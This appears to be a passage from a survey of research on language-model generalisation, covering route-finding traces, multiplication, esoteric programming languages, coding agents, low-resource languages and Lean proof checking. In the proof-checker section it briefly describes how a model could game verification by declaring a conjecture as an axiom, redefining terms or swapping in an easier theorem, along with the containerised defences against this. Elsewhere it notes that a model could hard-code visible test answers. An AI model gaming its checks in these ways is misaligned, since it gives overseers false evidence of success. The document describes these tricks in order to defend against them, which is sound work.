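| Map format | Reasoning trace | Trained sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | none | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Image | description | 80% | 29% | 3% |
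| Description | description | 86% | 58% | 2% |
| Grid | grid and description | 91% | 59% | 41% |
| Coordinates | none | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | description | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates | coordinates and description | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | A* | 98% | 89% | 74% |

With coordinate maps, description traces and coordinate traces led to almost the same accuracy on trained sizes, but on the hardest maps accuracy was 9 per cent with description traces and 75 per cent with coordinate traces. The training maps were identical, so the gap comes from how the solutions recorded the work.

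To separate the effect of map size from that of route length, Neuhaus and colleagues placed the training maps inside 10 × 10 grids and then varied only the distance to the treasure. Beyond the trained distances, accuracy was almost zero with description traces, 55 per cent with coordinates and description, and 62 per cent with A*. Training on every shortest route for each map, instead of one, raised accuracy with coordinates and description from 55 to 85 per cent without adding any maps.

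Other changes still caused failures. The longest training solution had 14 moves, and even the best formats failed when the shortest route needed more than 15. Turns also made routes harder to find. On maps of the trained sizes, models with A* traces solved 46 per cent when the shortest route needed five turns, but 10 per cent when it needed eight. A program that runs A* finds a route however many turns it contains, so the models had learned something less reliable than the algorithm whose steps they were writing.

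Further training on 1,000 maps whose shortest route needed all four directions of movement also helped. Accuracy rose from 17 to 55 per cent on larger maps of this kind, and from 1 to 41 per cent on 10 × 10 maps with the treasure beyond the trained distance.

### Multiplication and longer numbers

Multiplication was an early test of whether models learn procedures that work at any length. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems, covering most of the possible problems up to a certain size, such as three digits by three. The model was almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not solve this. The researchers also continued training on questions and answers for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, hoping for the late improvement seen with modular arithmetic, but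 the model still failed on larger problems.

Models could still get parts of a wrong answer right. The last digit of 347 × 268 must be 6, because 7 × 8 = 56, and the first digits of the product can often be estimated from the first digits of the two numbers. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned such shortcuts. They also argued that a model's success depended partly on having seen the same partial calculations in training, and that transformers might be inherently limited on problems with many steps. Their results concern GPT-3 and other models of its time, and they did not control GPT-3's original training text.

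The middle digits are harder. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four separate digit products and a carry from the columns to its right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared a model that failed after standard fine-tuning with one trained through implicit chain of thought, a method that teaches a model to carry out steps without writing them down. Only the successful model kept track of these distant dependencies. Adding a training penalty for failing to predict the running sum let a model learn the task without implicit chain of thought. A transformer could therefore represent the calculation, and at least part of the earlier failure came from the training signal.

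*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a version of the task in which the training data is fully known. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from random parameters on 808,000 problems, with numbers of four, five or seven digits. The models came to produce a mixture of long solutions, which were correct, and short answers without working, which were little better than random guesses. For two four-digit numbers, a random guess would be correct about once in 100 million attempts.

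Later work succeeded on much longer numbers. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews transformers that used special number formats and position encodings to do arithmetic on numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a much larger increase in length with Mamba, a state-space model, which reads text into a memory of fixed size. The researchers trained it on solutions that combined written reasoning with calls to a tool. In training, the first number in each multiplication had at most 20 digits, but the model multiplied correctly when that number had up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. Transformers trained on the same solutions generally did less well on longer numbers.

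This is 50 times the trained length, so a learned procedure can work far beyond its training examples, although a test result does not guarantee that the procedure is always correct.

### Why writing down the state helps

Column addition is a simpler example of how a procedure can extend to longer inputs. To add 478 and 256, we start from the right. 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1, and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which gives 734. Each step uses only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 200 possible cases, and sums of short numbers can cover them all. A thousand-digit sum takes more steps, but each step is still one of those 200 cases.

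This works only if the model can find the right digits and the current carry. Models often fail at this on longer numbers, which put digits in positions that training never used. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* reviews several formats that address this problem. Index hints label matching digits, position coupling gives related digits the same position code, and reversing a number lets the model write the units first, the order in which carries arise. Coordinate traces help in FrozenLake for a similar reason. The model writes the player's position after each move, so it does not have to reconstruct it from earlier moves.

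Writing down the state is not enough, because DataAlchemy's models also wrote down the intermediate string and the remaining operation. Their training data had one string length and few combinations, whereas the FrozenLake data included four map sizes and routes of many lengths. Zhao and colleagues found that length generalisation improved when they packed training text into groups, which exposed the models to a range of lengths. The gain from training on several routes per FrozenLake map also suggests that variety matters. No experiment here varies the state format and the variety of examples independently across all these tasks, so their relative importance is unclear.

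Training a model on detailed traces also limits what its success shows. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* criticises work that trained transformers on the step-by-step record of a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) built for the task, because the transformer then only has to memorise an algorithm that someone else supplied. This may be enough for a user who wants correct sums, but the correct sums are not evidence that a model can find the algorithm from examples.

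### Whether larger models behave differently

Small models trained on artificial puzzles may be a poor guide to large ones, because they lack the general knowledge that might lead a larger model to read F1 F1 as an instruction to do the same thing twice. Zhao and colleagues tested this objection by repeating their experiments on models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models did better on familiar or slightly changed tasks and needed less fine-tuning data to reach high accuracy, but they still failed after larger changes. The two fine-tuned models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, had the same difficulty, and the larger one did worse on new pairs of familiar operations.

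Neuhaus and colleagues found that size mattered more in FrozenLake. They tested three Qwen3.5 models with coordinate maps. The results below are for larger maps with a distant treasure.

| Training | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15% | 78% | 26% |
| Coordinate traces | 50% | 61% | 90% |
| Coordinates and description | 66% | 50% | 87% |
| A* traces | 75% | 83% | 88% |

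After fine-tuning, the largest model was the most accurate with every type of trace. The improvement is uneven, though, and three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend. The middle model's results also complicate the comparison with DataAlchemy. It solved 78 per cent of these maps without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on coordinate traces reduced this to 61 per cent, and adding descriptions reduced it to 50 per cent.

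Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can therefore damage a model's existing abilities. In DataAlchemy, the two large models trained for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats. Their failures may partly reflect this training, and they do not show how the original models would have responded to a prompt that explained F1 and F2 in words.

Larger language models are usually trained on more varied data. The largest DataAlchemy model was almost 50,000 times the size of the smallest, but the training data covered the same few operations throughout. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of model size but leaves out much of what distinguishes a large language model. Training such a model from scratch on fully controlled text would be very expensive. Benchmarks such as *EsoLang-Bench* instead give existing large models tasks that probably appear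 very rarely in their training data.

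## Tests of large models where training data is scarce

The training text of large models is usually private, so researchers estimate how well it covers a programming language by counting public code. *EsoLang-Bench* counts GitHub projects that have the language's name as a topic tag. In May 2026 there were 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

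These counts show that the last five languages are rare, but they are a poor measure of how rare. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files in an open collection of code searched by file type. By GitHub tags, the ratio is about one to 340, which is about 300 times higher. Neither measure includes tutorials or encyclopedia articles. A model may well have seen many Brainfuck programs, so success in Brainfuck shows at most that the model can cope with scarce data.

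### One set of problems in familiar and strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* consists of 80 short problems, 20 at each of four levels. An easy problem is to add two integers, and a medium one is to compute a factorial. Hard problems include checking whether brackets balance, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The model has to solve each problem in five languages:

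- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids of characters, and some characters change the direction of execution.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, with dialogue that does arithmetic.

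One easy problem asks for a program that reads a line of text and prints it. In Python this is

`print(input())`

and in Brainfuck it can be

`,[.,]`

The first comma reads a character into the current memory cell. The brackets enclose a loop that runs until the cell contains zero. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the second comma reads the next one. When there is nothing left to read, the comma stores a zero and the loop ends.

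Adding two integers takes only two lines of Python. In Brainfuck, `>[-<+>]<` adds the second cell to the first, moving 1 at a time. But the input "5" arrives as the character code 53, and a cell can hold only 0 to 255. The tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, so the program has to decode digits, handle minus signs, store large numbers across several cells and turn the result back into text.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each prompt contained a guide to the language and a description of the problem. In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, while Qwen and Kimi solved 79. The paper's detailed results for these two languages leave out o4-mini.

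The table shows the most problems any of the five models solved in each strange language. In the last column, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it.

| Language | Guide only | Guide and three worked examples | Guide and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2 of 80 | 3 | 5 |
| Befunge-98 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 | 1 |
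| Shakespeare | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The best result was GPT-5.4's in Befunge-98, where it solved 9 problems (11.2 per cent). Letting GPT-5.4 try each Befunge-98 problem eight times from the guide alone raised its score from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent. No model solved any problem above the easy level, even with repeated attempts.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.8 percentage points from worked examples, which matches the average change in the best score for each language. Across all 25 combinations of model and language, the average gain is 0.25 points.

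Examples helped much more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025). The researchers had a model write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones in later prompts. Accuracy rose from 16.67 to 30.82 per cent in the language Pyth and from 51 to 65 per cent in Minipy. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the difference to those languages' resemblance to Python, which lets a model reuse what it has learned. This is plausible, but the earlier study also chose examples that resembled the problem at hand, whereas *EsoLang-Bench* used the same three for every problem in a language.

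### Invalid programs and wrong programs

When GPT-5.4 had only the guide, 15 to 20 per cent of its attempts in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were invalid programs, and 35 to 60 per cent ran but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 per cent failed before they could run. The paper's explanation is that a model with a little training data learns to write valid programs but not correct ones, and a model with even less cannot learn the grammar.

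The paper's counts don't fit this explanation well. Whitespace has 125 tagged projects and Befunge-98 has 86, yet Whitespace is in the paper's scarcer group and Befunge-98 is in the better-supplied one. The strictness of each grammar may matter more. Brainfuck ignores every character that is not a command, so any text with balanced brackets is a valid program. A low rate of invalid Brainfuck programs is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the language.

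The zero for Whitespace also needs careful interpretation. The paper reports that models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, and that the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected it. The interpreter may have been stricter than the language, because the paper also says that visible characters have no effect in Whitespace. A more lenient interpreter might not have helped, though, because the spaces in an English sentence count as Whitespace commands.

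### Coding agents with an interpreter

Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs through connected software. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session, and its files stayed available throughout.

For each problem, the agent wrote a program, ran it on inputs it had made up, read the output and any error messages, and revised the program. It could repeat this without limit, then submit the program up to three times for grading on six hidden tests. The grader reported how the program had done but did not reveal the inputs or expected outputs. The tests came from a public dataset, so keeping them hidden depended on isolated workspaces and on the agents following the rules.

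| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

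GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. On the same four languages in *EsoLang-Bench*, it had solved 16 with feedback. Each agent ran three times in each language, and its score in a given language never varied by more than two problems.

The agents' scores on ordinary code did not predict these differences. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real Python projects, all six scored between 73.0 and 79.6 per cent. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.4 points below GPT-5.4 on that test, but 88.4 points below it in the strange languages.

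### Programs that write programs

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the target language instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming, and nothing in their instructions suggested it.

Suppose a Brainfuck program has to add the contents of cell 7 to cell 3. Someone writing by hand must remember what is in each cell and count the steps between them. A Python helper can calculate the distance, which is 4, and print

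`[-<<<<+>>>>]`

Starting at memory cell 7, this code repeatedly subtracts 1 from that cell, moves four cells left, adds 1 and returns. The Python code can name cells, for example `carry` or `sign`, and the agent can reuse the helper in the next problem.

Opus 4.6 changed its method when it reached the problem of adding two integers. It first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote Python helpers and used them to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests. In a session the researchers recorded under looser rules, Opus's first generator produced a program that stored each number in a single cell and passed only two tests. Opus corrected the generator to store each decimal digit separately and regenerated the whole program.

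### What changed besides the feedback

Feedback alone cannot explain the rise from 16 problems to 319, because GPT-5.4 had feedback in both studies. The earlier study, *EsoLang-Bench*, gave more feedback in one respect, since after each attempt it showed the model the input, expected output and actual output for all six tests that determined its score. A model could in principle have written a program that just stored the six answers.

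The agents had other advantages. They could run unlimited experiments, write tools in Python, and keep them for later problems. Their guides also differed. Their Brainfuck guide warned that numbers arrive as character codes, called this the most common source of errors, and listed short patterns for copying, adding and subtracting.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much the generators contributed by forbidding them. GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 98.8 to 36.25 per cent (from 79 problems to 29), and Opus's fell from 64 problems to 27. The benefit does not depend on Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus 63 when the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript instead, and 79 and 55 when they had to use Rust.

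The fall to 36.25 per cent probably overstates the effect of the generators. To enforce the ban, the researchers also removed the agents' command-line access, which may have made testing harder. Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 in *EsoLang-Bench*, so the other changes must have mattered too.

The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. They first gave the agents written advice drawn from Opus's successful sessions, such as building a generator, storing numbers as decimal digits and correcting the generator instead of its output. They then added working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

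| Brainfuck problems solved | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 80 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Knowing about the strategy barely helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, but they could use it once someone had built the tools for it. More interpreter runs did not make up for missing tools either. When the researchers raised the limit from 3 runs per problem to 30 and then removed it, Opus improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Haiku remained near the bottom.

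With a generator, the agent writes mostly Python, which training text covers extensively, and needs to know Brainfuck only for the short patterns inside the helpers. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is therefore compatible with the view that models do best close to their training data. But the agent still had to work out how to turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and to notice when the result was wrong. Training did not guarantee that it would, since Haiku had the same interpreter and was equally free to use Python.

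### Ordinary languages with little public code

Brainfuck's inventor wanted a language with the smallest possible compiler, and its few commands make it hard to write, so poor results in it could come from its design instead of from scarce data. Gleam and MoonBit are a better test in this respect, because their designers intended them for practical work and they resemble better-known languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* counts 2,900 GitHub projects in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python.

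The first stable version of Gleam came out in March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler became available that December. The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ends in October 2023, and that of Qwen 2.5 Coder in March 2024. The makers of Qwen 3 have not published a cutoff date. Early versions of both languages were already in use, with 560 Gleam projects and 7 MoonBit projects on GitHub before March 2024, so training data was scarce but may not have been entirely absent.

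The researchers translated three sets of programming tasks into both languages and ran each model ten times on every task. The table gives the average success rates on the hardest set, which has 227 tasks. Racket is an established language with about 22,200 projects.

| Model | Python | Java | Racket | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 59.3% | 32.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 86.4% | 52.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
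| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 70.6% | 72.6% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.0% | 64.7% | 28.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The models did better on easier tasks, scoring up to 20 per cent, but some of these tasks required almost no knowledge of the new language. One task was to compute the volume of a cube. The prompt already contained the first line of the MoonBit function, and the model only had to add `return l * l * l;`, which would also be correct in Java.

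Most failures were grammatical errors. These made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90 per cent of o3-mini's in Gleam, but typically less than 10 per cent in better-known languages. The prompts contained no guide, unlike those in *EsoLang-Bench*, so the models had to guess any rule missing from their training text. Adding five similar functions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on one of the easier Gleam sets from 7.6 to 15.5 per cent. Across the models, such examples reduced grammatical errors by about 15 per cent, and extracts from the documentation reduced them by about 9 per cent.

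All four models did better in Lua than in R on most of the task sets, although R has almost twice as many projects, so the amount of public code is not the only factor in performance. The researchers suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python.

### Further training on a small collection

The researchers also trained two Qwen models on the official documentation for Gleam and MoonBit and what code they could find in those languages. This came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit, each less than a millionth of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its larger model. To keep the answers out of the training data, the researchers removed files that contained functions with the same names as the test tasks. They also searched for shared sequences of eight tokens and checked the matches by hand.

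Success on the hard tasks rose to about 15 per cent. The training had to start from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, because further training can damage that ability. The researchers then restored it by arithmetic on the parameters:

new model = base model trained on the language + (instruction model − original base model)

The subtraction isolates the changes that taught an otherwise identical model to follow instructions, and the addition applies them to the model that had learned Gleam or MoonBit. This raised success on the hard tasks to more than 25 per cent, not far below what three of the four models in the table achieved in Racket.

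This is stronger evidence about scarcity than a comparison between languages, because the tasks and the language stay the same while the training data grows. A small amount of relevant text made a large difference, though most hard tasks still failed.

The near-zero scores are from older models. GPT-4o, o3-mini and the Qwen models in this study are far behind current systems. The *EsoLang-Bench* models are newer, but even GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the Gleam test on a current model would not isolate the effect of model improvements, because that model has probably also trained on much more Gleam code.

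### Scarce data or difficult languages

*EsoLang-Bench* argues that its low scores come mainly from scarce data rather than difficult tasks, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open mathematical questions. Those successes show that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, but they are little evidence of how well models solve simple problems in a notation that is hard to use.

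The agents' results suggest that the notation matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems without a generator and 79 with one, although it had seen no more Brainfuck in the second case. The generator removed much of the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck hard to write. But Gleam and MoonBit require no such bookkeeping, and older models still failed almost completely on the hard tasks. Both the notation and the scarcity of training data therefore seem to matter, but these studies don't show how much each contributes to a particular score.

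*EsoLang-Bench* acknowledges that separating them would require an artificial language of known difficulty and models trained on different amounts of it. DataAlchemy gives researchers this kind of control, but on much simpler tasks.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Translating a human language with little training data is a similar test. Kalamang, spoken in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, then tested them on new sentences. It scored their translations with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model scores were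 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the grammar book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences, and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model on such examples gave results comparable to those of a language model given the book.

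Stating a rule in the prompt therefore does not ensure that a model applies it, even when the rule is enough to determine the answer. The comparison of examples with documentation in Gleam and MoonBit also supports this, though less strongly. The translation results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and chrF counts partial overlap, so a translation can score fairly well and still reverse a sentence's meaning.

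### Games with unknown rules

In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games, the player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models at the time, with 0.50 per cent. The foundation's July report on Claude Opus 5 gives a score of 30.16 per cent, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives 62.7 per cent.

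These three results make it hard to argue from the March score that language models cannot infer unfamiliar rules, but they do not show what caused the improvement. The foundation keeps the scored games from the public, which limits memorisation. However, developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. If they did, the test is now closer to the training data than it was at first.

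The software around the model again made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, the common software that connects models to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the information available to the model during a long game. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because the higher score also reflects OpenAI's own software.

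### What six passed tests establish

The coding scores in this section count programs that passed a few tests, and some of those programs may still be wrong. In the published tests for adding two integers, for example, the largest result is 1,000. A Brainfuck program with room for only four digits could pass all six tests and still fail on 9,999 + 1.

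## How a proof checker gives certainty from an unreliable generator

Unlike a handful of tests, a proof of correctness covers every input, and a user can rely on it without knowing who or what produced it. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. The checker is sound if it accepts proofs only of statements that follow from the axioms, which the system assumes without proof.

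A formal proof is a finite series of steps. Each step is an axiom or the result of applying one of a few fixed rules to earlier steps, and the rules derive only true statements from true statements. If the axioms are true, each step in turn is true, including the conclusion. This holds whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a language model or a program that types characters at random. It doesn't depend on a training distribution, so it also holds in a domain without training data.

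The impossibility result from learning theory applies to a learner that must infer a rule from examples that do not determine it. It does not apply to a proof checker, because the checker's developers have written the rules into it.

### A short proof and two rejected ones

Lean is a proof assistant that many mathematicians and AI developers use. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as 5 is an expression of the type "whole number". Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give a simple example, the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

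`∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`

One proof is

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

The proof is a function that takes any two statements P and Q and a proof of "P and Q", which is a pair made of a proof of P (`hp`) and a proof of Q (`hq`). It returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. The theorem requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and `hq` and `hp` match that order, so Lean accepts the proof. This check covers all of the infinitely many choices of P and Q without testing them individually.

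Now suppose a language model claims that P alone implies "P and Q", and offers a similar proof:

`∀ P Q, P → P ∧ Q`

`fun P Q hp ↦ ⟨hp, hp⟩`

The claim is false when, for example, P is "2 + 2 = 4" and Q is "2 + 2 = 5". The second part of the pair should be a proof of Q, but `hp` is a proof of P, so Lean rejects the proof with a type error. Lean does this without finding the counterexample, and it would reject the proof no matter how often the false claim appeared in the model's training text.

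Lean would also reject `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hp, hq⟩` as a proof of the first theorem, because the parts are in the wrong order, even though the theorem is true. A rejection therefore shows only that this particular proof fails. Showing that a statement is false requires a proof of its negation.

### The kernel and what remains trusted

People usually build longer proofs with tactics, small programs that construct the expression for them. The tactics `intro P Q h; simp [h]` also prove the first theorem. Tactics can contain errors, and a model can write new tactics, but neither threatens soundness because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished expression.

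Most mathematics in Lean also relies on three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The axiom of choice gives an element of any type that has at least one.

A model could cheat without tampering with the kernel by changing what the kernel checks. It could declare the conjecture as an axiom, redefine "prime" so that the theorem becomes trivial, or prove an easier theorem under the same name. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes defences against such tricks. OEIS Open is a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models try to prove or refute open conjectures about integer sequences.

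Each model works in a container (a sealed-off software environment), and only the source text of its proof leaves that container. A second container compiles the text with a clean copy of Lean. A third runs SafeVerify, a program that replays every part of the submission through a fresh kernel and compares the result with a trusted copy of the target. The theorem must have the same name and type, the definitions must be identical, and the proof may use only the three standard axioms. The last condition excludes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, because it introduces its own axiom.

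A user who accepts a proof checked in this way still has to trust several things:

- Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers, which are the three that Adamczewski lists
- the consistency of the axioms, since a contradiction among them would make every statement provable
- the computer that runs the checks
- the match between the formal statement and what its author meant, which can fail when someone mistranslates the original problem.

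All but the last stay the same from one proof to the next, so experts can examine them once. Adamczewski also ran all the submissions from Claude Opus 4.8 through Comparator, a second, independent checker. It confirmed SafeVerify's acceptances except for five conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. Together, these differences lowered the model's score from 147 to 144.

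### Many attempts at one proof

A sound checker prevents a generator from establishing a falsehood, but it does not make the generator likely to prove anything. A program that types at random, for example, would almost never produce a proof that the checker accepts.

Suppose each attempt at a particular theorem gives a valid proof with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

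P(at least one valid proof) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001 and k = 5,000, this is about 99.3 per cent.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of being valid, about five of the 5,000 attempts will be valid. Without a checker, a user would have to find them among about 4,995 invalid attempts that may look just as good.

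A slightly unsound checker would not be good enough. If it accepted one invalid proof in every thousand, it would accept about five of the invalid attempts along with the five valid ones, so about half of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. More attempts would increase both numbers in proportion. Repeated attempts therefore require a far more reliable checker than a single attempt does.

The probability p must also be the model's chance of proving the particular theorem in question. A model that always proves one theorem in a thousand and never proves the others has an average success rate of 0.001 too, but repeated attempts would not prove any more theorems.

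Training affects p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A language model normally gives every string some probability, so p is rarely zero when a proof exists and is short enough to write, but it can be too small for the model to find the proof in practice. If a model gives each token of a 100-token proof a probability of 0.1, it writes that proof on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. At 0.9 per token, p is about 0.00003, and the model has about a 12 per cent chance of finding the proof in 5,000 attempts. At 0.95 per token, p is about 0.006, and success within 5,000 attempts is almost certain. Relevant training data can therefore determine whether a model ever finds a proof, but it does not affect whether an accepted proof is valid.

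### How AlphaProof makes its own training data

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean's verdicts to train the generator as well as to check its output. Hubert and colleagues first trained a network of 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs. Each example paired what remained to be proved with the tactic the author used next. When AlphaProof works on a problem, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left, while a search program tries the suggestions in Lean and follows the most promising ones.

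Few mathematical problems existed in Lean, so the team had a language model translate about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were inaccurate. The final version of the translator correctly translated 60 per cent of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, with one attempt at each. These errors mattered little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute. Only verified proofs and refutations went back into training. They made up 90 per cent of the training examples, and the rest came from Mathlib.

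For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and a program systematically changes the problem's assumptions. For the theorem that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 30, useful variants might be that it is divisible by 2, by 3 and by 5. After removing duplicates, the team had hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof then tries to prove or refute them, learns from the attempts that Lean verifies, and repeatedly retries the original problem.

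No training data close to the target problem existed beforehand, so the language model generates variants of the problem, the search produces candidate proofs, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. Without a checker, a model could still write solutions to the variants, but it would also train on its own mistakes.

The table shows AlphaProof's success rates on past non-geometry IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

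| Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computation increases by a factor of 360,000 and the success rate rises by 25 to 28 percentage points. The gains also varied by subject. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3 per cent of the combinatorics problems.

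At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two or three days of training on variants of the problem. The two it didn't solve were in combinatorics. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the team had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro guess hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. The guesses didn't need to be reliable because Lean could verify the refutations.

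Such specialised training is no longer the only successful approach. Adamczewski reports that, on the OEIS conjectures, general language models with a few simple tools have since outperformed AlphaProof Nexus, a later system that can use AlphaProof.

### Models that prove each answer

A checker can verify an answer through an exchange of questions and replies, called an interactive proof, instead of reading a complete written proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer a question and then prove the answer correct to a verifier, a fixed program that can send follow-up questions. The verifier may choose these questions at random, so its guarantee allows for a small probability of error, s.

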